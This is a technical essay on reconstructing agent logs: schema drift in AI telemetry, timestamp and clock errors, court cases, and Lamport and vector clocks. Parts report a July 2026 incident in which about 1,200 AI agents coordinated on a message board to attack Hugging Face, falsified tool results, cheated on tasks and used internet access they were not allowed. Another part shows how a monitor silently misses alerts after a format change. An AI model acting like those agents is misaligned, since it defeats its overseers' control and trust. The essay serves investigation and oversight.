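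The rule is considerate to operators but awkward for investigators. Two copies of the same program, running the same library version, can write different formats because somebody set a variable on one machine. The word "latest" also has no fixed meaning. When the operator upgrades the library, the format may change again although nobody has touched the setting. An investigator therefore needs to know the value of the variable, the library's version and the date of any change to either. (Even the documentation is inconsistent here: the page on agent spans applies the rule to libraries on version 1.36.0 or earlier, then gives the old default as 1.34.0 or earlier.)

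Groves surveyed the main libraries in May 2026 and found that OpenTelemetry's own Python library still wrote a format derived from version 1.28 by default, while newer frameworks such as AWS Strands had written the 1.37 format from the start. LiteLLM wrote both the old provider field and the new one. Adapters for two other products, Langfuse and OpenInference, replaced the standard fields with their own. The survey is one engineer's informal ranking, and some of these libraries will have changed since. Groves also warns that AI coding assistants tend to write code that uses the older format, because most existing code does, so a program's age is a poor guide to the format of its logs.

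OpenTelemetry created a separate repository for the definitions on 5 May 2026, and version 1.42.0 of the core conventions moved them there in June. *Moved*, the notice that replaced the old page, states that OpenTelemetry no longer maintains that page in the original repository. The core registry now marks gen_ai.provider.name and related fields as moved, and the old definitions count as deprecated. TrueFoundry, a company that sells AI infrastructure, explained in a blog post of 24 August that the deprecation refers only to where the definitions are kept, and that the fields remain in use. However, a validation tool that rejects every deprecated field would still reject them.

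Accounts differ on whether the conventions are stable. The project labels them "Development", its term for definitions that may still change. In August, TrueFoundry found the same label in the new repository and no release as of the 21st. Groves also gives the status as Development, but elsewhere in the same talk calls the gen_ai.request fields "stable". Part of the confusion may arise because a single span combines gen_ai fields, which are in development, with general fields that OpenTelemetry marks as stable, such as the server's address. Anyone writing a monitor should assume that the gen_ai names could change again.

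### A fall in alerts with no change in behaviour

Suppose a company's programs make 10,000 calls a day to OpenAI's models. A monitor selects records in which gen_ai.system equals "openai" and checks each call for signs that an agent is handling passwords it shouldn't have. It flags about 1% of calls, or about 100 a day.

One team then sets the opt-in variable, and its programs, which make 40% of the calls, start writing gen_ai.provider.name instead. The monitor now selects 6,000 records and raises about 60 alerts. The agents haven't changed, but a manager who sees on the chart that alerts fell by 40% might credit last month's security training. Checking the alert rate wouldn't reveal the problem either, because 60 alerts from 6,000 records is still 1%.

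A fall from 100 alerts to 60 is at least large enough to make somebody curious. If alerts average only five a day, the same proportional change reduces them to three, which is easy to miss because days with three alerts were already common. It is better to check the records themselves than the number of alerts.

| Check | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Records containing gen_ai.system | 100% | 60% |
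| Records containing gen_ai.provider.name | 0% | 40% |
| Test calls that raise an alert, out of 20 | 20 | 12 |
| Calls the monitor examined | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Calls on the provider's bill | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The first two rows are field-presence rates, which take little compute and would reveal the change within an hour. They work best when computed separately for each program and version, because a small program could switch completely and barely affect the overall rate. They can't detect a change in a field's meaning, since the field is still present.

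An operator can check that alerts still work after a format change by regularly making harmless calls that should raise an alert and confirming that they do. The table assumes that the operator spread 20 such calls across the company's programs in proportion to their traffic, so eight went through the team that switched. If all 20 had gone through an unaffected program, they would all have passed, so each program needs its own test. A test call with a known number of tokens, some of them cached, would also catch a change in how a library counts tokens.

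The comparison with billing is useful because the provider counts calls independently of the customer's logs. It has to use the number of records the monitor examined, because the number that reached the collector is still 10,000. Small differences are normal, since the provider may treat failed or repeated calls differently or end its day in another time zone, so a sensible threshold might be a few per cent. The comparison also catches overcounting, such as the total of 14,000 that would result if the switched programs wrote both fields and an analyst added the two counts together.

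After finding the fault, the company should make the filter accept either field and rerun it over the stored records from the day of the change onward. If 30 days had passed, the monitor would have skipped 120,000 calls, and at the usual rate about 1,200 of them would have raised alerts. If the company has kept only the alerts, it can't identify those calls.

### The Danish phone-data case

Denmark reviewed thousands of criminal cases in 2019 and 2020 because errors in converting phone records had gone uncorrected for years. Danish prosecutors use these records to show who called whom and roughly where a phone was, based on the mast it connected to. The government had decided against requiring a standard format, and four phone companies supplied the raw records in formats of their own. From November 2010, a police unit called Telecentret converted the records to a uniform layout before sending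 them to investigators. The consultancy Deloitte later counted 100 different raw formats, 53 of which appeared only once, according to the final report of the independent group that oversaw the review (Den uafhængige kontrol- og styregruppe i teledatasagen, *Afrapportering*, 2021).

In their joint account, *Redegørelse om teledatasagen* (2019), the national police and the prosecution service blame most of the missing rows on a timer that sent out each file after a set period, whether or not the conversion had finished. These losses had little to do with formats. From 2017 the limit was one hour. The system was supposed to send the complete file later, but it didn't always. A software update, probably in May 2013, made the problem worse by slowing the process down. It also introduced a silent failure of the kind described above. When loading stopped partway through a section of a file, the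 software went on to the next section without warning anyone.

Other errors were schema drift. From a system change that Telecentret dated to November 2016 until June 2018, the converter discarded one company's records of services such as call forwarding. Faulty translation between coordinate formats shifted the recorded positions of masts by 100 to 220 metres in nearly 350 deliveries. Deloitte also found that IMEI numbers, which identify handsets, often didn't match the raw data, typically because of rounding, and that some phone numbers had lost their leading zeros or been converted to scientific notation. Software makes these changes when it treats identifiers as quantities.

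Police districts reported discrepancies to Telecentret for years, but its staff usually took them for temporary technical problems or user errors. When staff discovered the coordinate error in November 2016, they corrected the software but apparently didn't tell the districts. The error came up again in July 2019, when the police in North Zealand asked about an old case.

Lentz and Sunde (2021) explain in *The use of historical call data records as evidence* that lost rows worried lawyers most because a missing row might have supported a defendant's alibi, and its absence could make the defendant seem dishonest. They think misplacing a mast in the records by a couple of hundred metres would rarely affect a case.

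In August 2019 Denmark's Director of Public Prosecutions banned prosecutors for two months from using phone data in trials. Privacy International's *Flaws in geolocation data collection jeopardise criminal proceedings in Denmark* reported that the country had released 32 prisoners during a review of 10,700 cases, and warned that many innocent people might have been convicted.

Rigsadvokaten's *Opsamling på tematilsyn om teledata* (2021), the Director's summary, states that a task force reviewed about 5,000 closed cases in which the defendant had denied guilt and gone to prison, and found no grounds to reopen or appeal any of them. The oversight group checked a sample and agreed. Its report mentions one case in which the errors could have affected the outcome, although the task force decided that they did not meet the legal conditions for reopening it. The task force had prioritized cases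 with the most serious consequences, and the Justice Ministry ended the review without extending it to the remaining cases. The result is reassuring about the cases reviewed, but it depended partly on luck and on the other evidence in them, because the converter's errors could as easily have affected a record that decided a case.

### What counts as one record

Deloitte's first report found lost rows in 5.8% of the police's data requests. In January 2020, Deloitte corrected this figure to 7.9%, or 1,538 of 19,501 requests. Telecentret had converted some files again after finding faults in them, and Deloitte had mistakenly counted both versions. The corrected analysis used only the latest version of each file.

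The effect is much larger for the message board in the July 2026 attack. The copy that OpenAI gave METR had about 1.2 million entries beginning with "zz", the prefix that agents used to make their messages appear first in a listing. Counting each entry as a message would greatly overstate the number of messages, because agents could post only short pieces of text and broke each file into hundreds or thousands of entries. METR identified about 63,000 ordinary messages and about 6,000 files, and the remaining entries probably held a few thousand more messages and a few hundred more files, for a total of a little over 70,000.

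Counting log entries gives a different picture of the agents' activity than counting messages and files. If each entry were treated as a post, 1.2 million entries from roughly 1,200 agents would average 1,000 posts per agent in under a week. Counting messages and files gives an average of about 60. Trends would change too. An agent that uploaded one large program could produce more entries in an hour than all the others did by talking, and a chart of entries would show this as a burst of conversation. METR estimated that about 60% of messages and files concerned the attack on Hugging Face by the afternoon of 11 July. The same calculation on raw entries would mostly measure the size of the files.

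The prefix was also a kind of schema, which the agents had invented and could have abandoned at any time. A filter on "zz" would miss any agent that ignored the custom. With any log, it is good practice to sample the entries that a filter excludes. METR's investigators worked with an OpenAI researcher to examine the 18.8 million entries excluded by this filter. They concluded that these did not look like deliberate communication, although most seemed to come from agents' attempts to cheat on their tasks.

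### Keeping old records readable

The remedies are well established in other kinds of software, and they work best in combination.

The first measure is to put a schema version in every record. Stating it once in the documentation isn't enough, because programs upgrade on different days and one log may mix several versions. The program's version number can't replace the schema version, as the opt-in variable shows. OpenTelemetry provides a schema URL that identifies the version of the conventions in use. This may not yet help much with the generative AI conventions, because an undated copy of the new repository's introductory page has only "TODO" under the schema URL heading.

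Compatibility rules limit how a schema may change. Backward compatibility means that a new program can read old records, which an investigator needs. Forward compatibility means that an old program can read new records, which matters for a monitor that nobody has upgraded yet. Two widely used data formats, Apache Avro and Google's Protocol Buffers, achieve compatibility in different ways.

Avro compares the schema that the writer used with the one that the reader expects, and matches fields by name. A developer can rename a field safely by listing the old name as an alias in the reader's schema:

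```
{"name": "provider_name", "type": "string", "aliases": ["system"]}
```

If the reader's schema has a field that the writer's schema lacks, Avro uses the reader's default value or, if there is none, reports an error. It can convert a whole number to a decimal, but not text to a number. If a record contains a category that isn't in the reader's schema, Avro reports an error unless that schema names a fallback.

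Protocol Buffers gives each field a number and stores the number instead of the name. Renaming a field therefore has no effect on stored binary records, but reusing a retired number would make old records decode wrongly. Developers can mark retired numbers as reserved so that the software rejects any attempt to reuse them. In proto3, one version of the format, a missing numeric field reads as zero unless the developer turns on presence tracking for that field. Without it, someone reading a log can't tell whether a model produced no tokens or the record has no token count. The newer "editions" of the format, which date from 2023 onwards, track presence by default.

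Neither format can detect a change in what a field means. If a field called input_tokens starts to include cached text, it is still a whole number with the same name and position. The only protection is a rule that developers use a new field name whenever the meaning changes.

A schema registry can enforce these rules. It stores every version of every schema and gives each version an identifier, which programs put in their records and readers later use to fetch the right schema. When a developer submits a new version, the registry compares it with earlier ones and rejects it if it breaks the rules. OpenTelemetry has a tool called Weaver that can check a program's actual output against the project's list of fields, and Groves recommends it because libraries' claims of compatibility are often wrong. OpenTelemetry also publishes a machine-readable list of its renamings, with the old name, the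 new name and the reason for each, so a team can generate its translation table automatically. A copy of the registry should be archived with the logs so that readers can still look up the identifiers after the service has shut down.

When a log format changes, programs can write both versions for a while. *Align ai_observability OTel emission to GenAI semantic conventions*, a plan for AI features in the website software Drupal, proposes writing the standard fields alongside the old ones and removing the old ones in a later major version. Writing both takes more storage and risks double counting. For oversight it still seems better than OpenTelemetry's abrupt switch, because monitors built for the old fields keep working while their owners update them.

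The most important remedy is to keep the raw records beside the parsed ones. The Danish review was possible only because Telecentret still had most of the companies' original files. Police districts could count the rows in both versions, ask for a new conversion where the counts differed, and use a program to identify the rows that had been missing. Even so, Deloitte found usable pairs of raw and converted data for only 46.6% of requests. It also had to match rows by their time to the second, so it could not pair rows that shared the same time. A unique identifier, assigned before conversion and kept through it, would have solved that problem. Raw records take up space and may hold private data, which is a reason to restrict access to them and set a deletion date. That date should fall well after the period in which anyone is likely to question the results.

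Raw records are useful only to someone who can decode them. Accident investigators, for example, can't interpret a flight recorder's data without a decoding document for the particular aircraft. An organisation should therefore archive each version of its parser along with its settings, translation tables and a few sample records with the correct output. The samples let a later investigator confirm that an old parser still works on a new machine before relying on it for evidence. A common standard such as ISO/IEC 24970, on the logging of AI systems, might reduce the number of formats but would not help with logs that already exist.

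## Placing events at the right time

Once investigators can read a record's fields, they next establish when the event happened. To use a timestamp, they need to know which event it marks, which clock produced it, and its time zone, format and precision. A mistake about each of these produces different symptoms.

| Question | Example of an error | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Which event does it mark? | Taking ingestion time for event time | A burst of records after an outage |
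| Which clock produced it? | Comparing two machines without allowing for their offsets | Replies that seem to precede their requests, by a similar amount each time |
| What zone and format is it in? | Ignoring daylight saving; reading seconds as milliseconds | A one-hour error that starts or stops when the clocks change; dates in January 1970 |
| How precise is it? | Treating a time rounded to the minute as exact | Nearly every time ends in :00 |

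Suppose an agent's machine loses its network connection at 09:00 and sends 300 stored records when it reconnects at 11:00. A timeline based on ingestion time would show 300 actions within a few seconds. The recorded durations can reveal the mistake, because calls that ran one after another for 90 minutes can't have happened in a few seconds. Event time can also mislead, since it may mark either the start or the end of an operation. If a program logs a 40-minute command when it finishes, the command will appear after everything that happened while it ran.

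Some devices set their clocks from another device. In *Was the clock correct?*, Vanini and colleagues describe the case of Richard Dabate, whom a jury convicted in 2022 of murdering his wife. Dabate said that an intruder had killed her at about 9:05 a.m., but her Fitbit activity tracker recorded movement until 10:05. The defence argued that the tracker's times depended on the device it synchronised with, whose clock might have been wrong. A prosecution expert considered an hour's error very unlikely. The victim's phone also recorded Facebook activity at about 9:40, but this would not be an independent check if the tracker had set its clock from the phone.

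Daylight saving makes some local times ambiguous. On 1 November 2026, clocks in New York went back an hour at 2 a.m., so the hour from 1:00 to 2:00 happened twice. A record from that night stamped 01:30, with no zone, could mean 05:30 or 06:30 UTC. An easy mistake is to convert old records using today's UTC offset. Applying New York's winter offset to records from July places them all an hour late. Some files can be used to check the zone. SANS, a security training organisation, describes an Android file of Wi-Fi connections that holds both a local time and a timestamp that examiners can convert to UTC, and the difference between the two gives the zone.

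Computers usually store a time as a count from some starting date. Unix time counts seconds from the start of 1970. Vanini and colleagues found the value 1695651904 in a web address, which means 14:25:04 UTC on 25 September 2023. A parser set to read milliseconds would date it to 20 January 1970. Anyone looking at the whole timeline would notice the error, but a search limited to September 2023 would miss the record. Tamma, Skulkin and colleagues (2018) explain in *Practical Mobile Forensics* that the Chrome browser's time format counts microseconds from the start of 1601. If a program counts from 1970 instead, its dates will be 369 years late.

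The number of digits in a timestamp shows how finely the program recorded the time, not whether the clock was right. Mixing coarse timestamps with fine ones can put events in the wrong order. The FAT file system, still common on memory cards, stores modification times in two-second steps and only a date for the last access. If a timeline program fills in midnight for the missing time, the access will appear to come before everything else on that date.

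### The phone search in Commonwealth v. Read

An accurate timestamp can mislead when its label describes the wrong event. That seems to have happened in Commonwealth v. Read, a Massachusetts murder case. Prosecutors accused Karen Read of hitting her boyfriend, Boston police officer John O'Keefe, with her car in the early hours of 29 January 2022 and leaving him in the snow. Her lawyers argued that other people had killed him and framed her.

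Read and two other women found O'Keefe at about 6 a.m. One of them, Jennifer McCabe, testified that Read then told her to search the web for how long it takes to die in the cold. But a report from Cellebrite software, which extracts and analyses phone data, showed 2:27 a.m. beside McCabe's misspelt search, "hos long to die in cold". WBUR (2024) reported that Read's lawyer used this at the first trial to suggest that McCabe had made the search hours before anyone found O'Keefe. Boston 25 News reported that Richard Green, a defence expert, testified that the search took place at 2:27. *Digital forensic lessons from the Karen Read trial*, a notice from Magnet Forensics, which also makes forensic software, credits an affidavit by Green with winning Read access to additional evidence.

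The first trial ended without a verdict. At the second, in 2025, Ian Whiffin of Cellebrite testified that he had recreated the data on test devices and found that the timestamp marked when the user brought the browser tab into focus. As Patkin (2025) reported in *Karen Read murder trial*, Whiffin said that McCabe had opened the tab to look at youth sports websites, then used it for two searches about the cold at 6:23 and 6:24. He showed the jury that the timestamp did not change when he made further searches in the same tab. He agreed that Cellebrite's label for the field, "last viewed time", was misleading. According to WHDH's *Jennifer McCabe set to retake the stand after off day* (2025), he said that Cellebrite removed the timestamp from its reports in 2023 because of his tests.

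Jessica Hyde, another examiner who testified for the prosecution, compared the traces the search had left on the phone. Patkin (2025) reported in *Karen Read trial jurors hear from digital expert* that only one of them had the 2:27 time. Hyde put the search at 6:24 "to a scientific degree of certainty". The defence pointed out that Hyde's report had called the definitive reason for the 2:27 time "unknown".

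The experts also described the timestamp slightly differently. CBS News' *Forensic expert Jessica Hyde testifies at Karen Read trial* quotes Hyde as saying that it was when the tab "was either opened or brought from the background". Boston 25 News reported her as saying that it could be when the tab went into the background. The exact trigger is therefore a little unclear, but in every version the timestamp records something that happened to the tab, not the time of the search. Both experts appeared for the prosecution, and Whiffin worked for the company whose software was in dispute. However, he admitted that his employer's label was wrong, and other examiners can repeat the test.

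Cellebrite's software had also marked the search as deleted, which suggested that McCabe had tried to hide it. Hyde explained that the record came from a write-ahead log, a file that holds changes to a database before the database stores them permanently. The log can contain both deleted data and data the phone hasn't saved yet, so finding a record there doesn't show that anyone deleted it.

Another argument was about which clock had produced a time. Green had testified at the first trial that O'Keefe's phone showed three different times for the same data, up to three minutes apart. Whiffin thought the confusion came from how one program displayed the phone's power log, with separate columns for monotonic, baseband and display time. A monotonic clock counts steadily from a starting point, such as the last restart, and ignores changes to the displayed time. The baseband is the part of a phone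 that handles its radio connection. Whiffin warned examiners not to treat these values as accurate timestamps.

In June 2025 the jury acquitted Read of murder and manslaughter and convicted her of drunk driving. It did not have to decide when McCabe made the search.

Agent logs can create a similar problem. The newer OpenTelemetry conventions put the whole exchange in one span, so a message that a user sent at 09:00 may appear again in a span that began at 11:00. A program that gives every message its span's start time would then place that message two hours late. Investigators can use Whiffin's method here too, by running a test session, noting the real times and checking what each field records.

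### Offset and drift

Clock errors are a separate problem, and a simple model covers most of them:

```
reading = true time + offset + drift × elapsed time
```

The offset is the clock's error at a chosen starting moment, and elapsed time starts from that moment. A drift of 50 parts per million adds 0.00005 seconds of error every second, or 4.3 seconds a day and a little more than two minutes a month.

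With two time anchors, an investigator can work out both a clock's offset and its drift rate. Suppose that, according to two anchors, a machine's clock was 0.5 seconds fast on 1 November and 43.7 seconds fast at the same hour on 11 November. It gained 43.2 seconds in ten days, which is 50 parts per million. Halfway between, on 6 November, it would have been 22.1 seconds fast, so the investigator would subtract 22.1 seconds from timestamps recorded then.

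This calculation assumes that the clock ran at a steady rate and that nobody adjusted it between the anchors. Temperature changes the rate slightly, and synchronisation causes larger departures from the straight line. If the same machine corrected its clock once a day, the error would climb to 4.3 seconds and drop back to zero each time. If both anchors fell just after a correction, the clock would appear perfect, even though most records between them would be wrong by a second or more. Many synchronisation programs correct small errors by running the clock slightly fast or slow for a while. They correct large errors with a jump, and a backward jump can give a later event an earlier timestamp.

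Computers now normally synchronise their clocks automatically, but some clocks are still wrong. Vanini and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which wrong clocks on users' computers were a major cause of security-certificate errors in the Chrome browser.

### How a computer estimates its own error

Most computers that synchronise over a network use the Network Time Protocol (NTP) or a simpler relative of it. The computer asks a server for the time, and the exchange produces four timestamps:

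```
T1   computer sends the request      computer's clock
T2   server receives the request     server's clock
T3   server sends the reply          server's clock
T4   computer receives the reply     computer's clock
```

The computer wants to know its offset, *o*, but the messages also take time to travel. Let *a* be the request's travel time and *b* the reply's, and assume that the server's clock is right. If the computer's clock is fast, T1 is too high by *o*, and the request arrives *a* seconds after it left. T4 is also too high by *o*, and comes *b* seconds after T3. So:

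```
T1 − T2 = o − a
T4 − T3 = o + b
```

Averaging the two gives the estimate:

```
estimated offset = [(T1 − T2) + (T4 − T3)] / 2
                 = o + (b − a) / 2
```

(NTP's specification subtracts in the opposite direction, which gives the correction to add to the computer's clock.)

If the two journeys take equally long, the last term is zero and the estimate is exact. The computer can't measure *a* and *b* separately, but it can measure their sum, the round-trip delay, by taking the total waiting time and subtracting the time the server spent preparing its reply:

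```
delay = (T4 − T1) − (T3 − T2) = a + b
```

Neither travel time can be negative, so the difference between them can't be larger than their sum, which is the round-trip delay. The error in the estimate is half that difference, so it is at most half the round-trip delay.

Suppose a computer's clock is exactly 15 seconds fast, the request takes 30 milliseconds to reach the server, the server spends 1 millisecond on it, and the reply takes 50 milliseconds to return.

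| Timestamp | Value |
|---|---|
| T1 | 09:14:15.000 |
| T2 | 09:14:00.030 |
| T3 | 09:14:00.031 |
| T4 | 09:14:15.081 |

The differences are 14.970 and 15.050 seconds, so the estimated offset is their average, 15.010 seconds. The delay is 80 milliseconds, and the error can be at most half of that, 40 milliseconds. The actual error is 10 milliseconds, half the difference between the two journey times. An investigator who finds an offset in a synchronisation log should therefore also look for the delay, which shows how large the error could be. The limit on the error doesn't hold if the server's clock is wrong or if someone changes the computer's clock during the exchange.

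The same reasoning works on ordinary records of a request and its result, and it can put limits on the earlier estimate that the agent's machine in the sample record was about 15 seconds fast. By that machine's clock, the command ran from 09:14:06.838 to 09:14:07.250. The outside server recorded the file's arrival at 09:13:52, but it logs only whole seconds, so the file could have arrived at any time from 09:13:52 to just before 09:13:53. If the command waited for the upload to finish, the file arrived while the command was running, and the agent's machine was between 13.8 and 15.3 seconds fast. Most of that uncertainty comes from the missing fractions of a second in the server's log.

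### Testing a clock after the fact

Investigators often receive a machine with no useful synchronisation log, and its clock may be right today even if it was wrong during the incident. They then have to reconstruct the clock's past behaviour from the remaining timestamps.

One approach is to compare the times that two clocks recorded for the same events. Schatz, Mohay and Clark (2006) did this with web browsing. A browser records when it loaded each page, using the computer's clock, and a proxy server (a machine that passes on web requests for a whole network) may log the same requests by its own clock. The difference between the two times is the offset between the clocks, and repeating the comparison for many pages shows how that offset changed. A steady change indicates drift, while a sudden jump suggests that someone or something adjusted the clock. Schatz and colleagues also observed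 real computers and found that their clocks didn't behave as investigators commonly assume. The method needs a second log that somebody has kept and will share, and it can't cover periods when nobody was browsing.

*Hypothesis-Based Investigation of Digital Timestamps* (Willassen, 2008) proposes a way to test a clock without any outside source. The investigator starts with a hypothesis about the clock's history, such as "always right" or "two hours fast after 3 November", and uses it to correct every timestamp. Willassen gives two tests that can disprove the hypothesis.

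The first test uses pairs of events in which one depended on the other. If the corrected time of the cause is later than that of its effect, the hypothesis is false. In Willassen's example, an event is timestamped 9 February 2003, but an event that depended on it is timestamped 12 December 2002, so the clock can't have been right the whole time.

The second test is to look for times that the clock should never have shown. If someone moved the clock forward from 12:00 to 14:00 on 3 November, it would have skipped the times in between, so a record stamped 13:10 that day refutes this hypothesis. The same test works on a computer that supposedly kept New York local time, because clocks there skipped the hour after 2 a.m. on 8 March 2026.

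A hypothesis that passes both tests is consistent with the records but may still be false. Willassen argues that it deserves more confidence as the number of timestamps and causal links grows, because a false hypothesis then has more chances to fail. That is reasonable for clocks that somebody adjusted partway through, but the tests cannot detect a constant error, however many timestamps and links there are. If a clock has always been an hour slow, every cause is still timestamped before its effect, and the clock has skipped no times. The paper illustrates the first test with four timestamps and reports no trial on a real machine.

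Vanini and colleagues look for time anchors, which are times from an outside source already stored on the machine. For example, a saved web page may contain the server's time alongside the computer's own. They also look for anomalies in the machine's own records, such as a photo numbered after another but dated before it. In each experiment, they made two identical copies of a Windows 10 virtual machine (a simulated computer), set the clock back on one, and performed the same actions on both.

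In the first experiment, the researchers set one machine's clock back from 16:04 to 13:09 and ran a Google search. The browser's history recorded the search at 13:10:52, but the web address of the results page contained an outside time of 16:05:55. The difference of 2 hours 55 minutes matches the change to the clock. Saved copies of web pages showed about the same difference. A search is an easy case because it leaves outside times in the browser's records, so the investigator can tell whether the clock was right at that moment.

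Even so, some apparent anchors were misleading. On the machine with the correct clock, many saved pages had server times that differed from the computer's by hours or days. Vanini and colleagues suggest that some servers' clocks were wrong, or that the server times showed when somebody had uploaded the pages. They also closed the search tab and reopened it 49 minutes later. The browser reused the old web address, which contained the old time, so someone relying on that record would conclude that an accurate clock was 49 minutes fast. An investigator needs several anchors from independent sources and has to check what event each outside time marks.

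The second experiment concerned the creation of a file, which leaves no timestamp from an outside source. An investigator can check the nearest anchors before and after it, but even if both are accurate, the clock could have been wrong in between. Somebody could set the clock back five hours at 3 p.m., open a file, which the computer would record at 10:02 a.m., and then correct the clock. The record would fall between two accurate anchors from that morning.

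On the machine with the correct clock, the nearest anchors were 96 minutes before the file's creation and 71 minutes after it. Vanini and colleagues rated this as weak evidence that the clock was right, and were somewhat more confident after finding no anomalies. The other machine had plenty. Its security log recorded a change from 17:01:26 to 13:07:31, and in the browser's history, entry 117 had a time of 16:55:34 while entry 118 had 13:21:29. The next anchor after the file's creation also showed that the clock was slow. (The paper puts the error at that anchor at about 2 hours 55 minutes, but its own settings and the Windows logs show about 3 hours 54 minutes. The lower figure may have come from the search experiment.)

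These experiments show that the method can work, but they used only four virtual machines, which is too few to show how often it would. The researchers set clocks back but never forward, assumed that the outside servers were accurate, and did not consider timestamps that someone had edited later. They also had to search for anchors by hand because Plaso, a widely used program for building timelines, did not extract all the outside times they needed.

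### Rebuilding the times in the July transcripts

The July 2026 transcripts had approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not feasibly reconstruct the missing times within its limits on time and computing power, so the investigators from METR and Redwood estimated them, with AI agents doing much of the work. The investigators put their method together quickly on their second visit and substantially revised it on their third.

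The investigators began by looking for places where agents had learned the real time. Some agents had run the "date" command, which prints the computer's time, and others had received a web response with a fresh date in it, often because they had internet access that they weren't supposed to have. A program extracted these times. It accepted a date only if it came from the right kind of tool call and result and was consistent with the order of the transcript and the run's start and end times. To cover the early part of a run, the investigators sometimes used the creation time of the agent's first post on the message board, if they could match the post to the command that had created it.

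Between two anchors, they spread the time evenly over the messages in the transcript, counting each action or piece of reasoning as one step. If messages 200 and 220 have known times of 10:00:00 and 10:10:00, each of the 20 steps between them gets 30 seconds, so the estimate for message 205 is 10:02:30. The method works well if the steps take similar amounts of time. But if one command before message 205 took eight minutes and the other 19 steps shared the remaining two, the true time would be about 10:08:25, nearly six minutes later than the estimate.

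Before the first anchor and after the last, the investigators extended the line from nearby anchors if at least four fitted it well. Otherwise, they interpolated to the approximate start or end of the run. They also adjusted the method for resets of the agents' containers, but OpenAI redacted the details.

In about 139,000 tests of the method, they removed one known time, estimated it from the times around it, and compared the estimate with the original.

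| Result | Error |
|---|---|
| Median | About 12 seconds |
| 90th percentile | About 1 minute |
| Share within 5 minutes | 99.8% |
| Fifth-largest error | About 20 minutes |
| Largest error | About 9 hours |

These figures describe the error at places where a known time had others nearby, and most actions may not be in such places. To be included in the test, an anchor needed another on each side and had to meet a further condition on proximity. Consider an agent that checks the time every minute for two hours and then never again in the next ten. It would supply more than 100 tests, all from the first two hours. The ten hours in which the estimates are least reliable would supply none. METR acknowledges this bias and notes that it would have been better to test every known time, including those near the ends of runs. (Within the dense stretches, the test may slightly overstate the error,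 because removing a known time leaves a wider gap than the method normally has to fill.)

A fairer test is to choose actions without regard to where the anchors are and look up their true times. The investigators came closer to this by asking OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. Ten were anchors, whose times were accurate to within a few seconds. The other ten lay between anchors, and their estimated times were accurate to within a few minutes. This was useful confirmation from a separate source, but the sample was too small to reveal much about rare, large errors. If one estimate in 20 were badly wrong, a random sample of ten would miss the problem about 60% of the time. None of the ten came before the first anchor or after the last, where METR warns that some estimates could be off by hours.

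The estimated timestamps are good enough for METR's hourly charts, such as those showing when agents joined the attack, but much less reliable for deciding which of two agents did something first. At least three agents seem to have falsified tool results before the agent whose technique others later copied. METR doesn't know why their discoveries didn't spread, and lists wrong timestamps as one possible explanation. METR's analysis also dated one apparent falsification to before the message board existed. METR thinks that date is mistaken, and suggests that the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was far off, or the agent had not falsified anything.

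## Working out which event came first

Timestamps accurate enough for an hourly chart can still put two events in the wrong order. The risk is common because examiners rely heavily on timelines, which they usually build by sorting records by timestamp. In a 2024 survey that Breitinger and colleagues cite, 80.3% of practitioners used timelines "often" or "almost always".

Suppose Dana uses a company's task server to tell an agent to delete a folder of old files. The server's clock is right, but the clock on the agent's machine is four seconds behind. Meanwhile, a second agent, on a third machine with an accurate clock, deletes a different folder for another task.

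| Event | True time | Time in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Server writes Dana's instruction and sends it | 12:00:02.0 | 12:00:02.0 |
| First agent receives it | 12:00:02.6 | Not logged |
| Second agent deletes its folder | 12:00:03.0 | 12:00:03.0 |
| First agent deletes its folder | 12:00:03.5 | 11:59:59.5 |

On the sorted timeline, the first agent deletes its folder 2.5 seconds before Dana asks it to, so it seems to have acted unprompted. The deletion actually came 1.5 seconds after the instruction, but the clock was four seconds slow. Any error larger than 1.5 seconds would have reversed the two events. Even with accurate clocks, many events in a large system are likely to share a timestamp, according to Rutgers' introduction *Logical clocks*, and sorting can't show which of those came first.

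### The happened-before relation

The instruction must have come before the deletion it caused, whatever the clocks showed. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, based a definition on this idea. Lamport treats a system as a set of processes that send each other messages, with the events in each process forming a single sequence. One event happened before another if any of these holds:

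1. Both belong to the same process, and the first comes earlier in its sequence.
2. The first is the sending of a message, and the second is the receipt of that message.
3. A chain of such steps leads from the first to the second.

In the example, the server sent the instruction before the agent received it (rule 2), and the agent received it before deleting the folder (rule 1). So the server sent the instruction before the agent deleted the folder (rule 3).

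No chain connects the second agent's deletion to any of the other events. Lamport calls such events concurrent, even if they happen at different times. The two deletions were half a second apart, but neither could have influenced the other.

The happened-before relation shows only that one event could have influenced another. The first agent might have received Dana's instruction, ignored it, and deleted the folder because the disk was full. An investigator can use the relation to rule out a cause but needs other evidence to confirm one.

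### Lamport clocks and vector clocks

Following chains by hand works for four events but not for thousands. Lamport's solution was to have each process number its events with a counter, now called a Lamport clock:

```
own event, or sending:  counter = counter + 1
                        (a message carries the sender's counter)
receiving:              counter = max(own counter, message's counter) + 1
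```

A vector clock extends this by giving each process a list of counters, one for every process in the system:

```
own event, or sending:  add 1 to own entry
                        (a message carries the sender's whole list)
receiving:              for each entry, keep the larger of the two values,
                        then add 1 to own entry
```

The blog post *Who invented vector clocks?* traces vector clocks to papers from 1988 and 1989 by Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern, who apparently worked independently.

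Assume that the server had already counted six events, the first agent three and the second agent four, with no messages between them. The clocks would then read:

| Event | Lamport clock | Vector clock [server, first agent, second agent] |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 7 | [7, 0, 0] |
| First agent receives it | 8 | [7, 4, 0] |
| First agent's deletion | 9 | [7, 5, 0] |
| Second agent's deletion | 5 | [0, 0, 5] |

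If one event could have affected another, it has the lower Lamport number. Sorting by these numbers therefore puts the instruction before the deletion it caused. But a lower number doesn't prove that an event came first. The second agent's deletion has the lowest number of the four, although it took place a second after the instruction. Lamport also shows how to turn the numbers into a complete order by breaking ties with an arbitrary ranking of the processes. This is useful when several computers need to agree on an order, but that order may not match the one in which the events happened.

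Vector clocks can distinguish ordered events from concurrent ones. One event happened before another if and only if no counter in its list is larger than the matching counter in the other event's list and at least one is smaller. The instruction, at [7, 0, 0], therefore happened before the deletion at [7, 5, 0]. The two deletions, at [7, 5, 0] and [0, 0, 5], are concurrent because each has a counter larger than the other's matching counter. Every message has to carry a counter for each agent, so a system with 1,200 agents, roughly the number on the July message board, would need 1,200 counters in every message.

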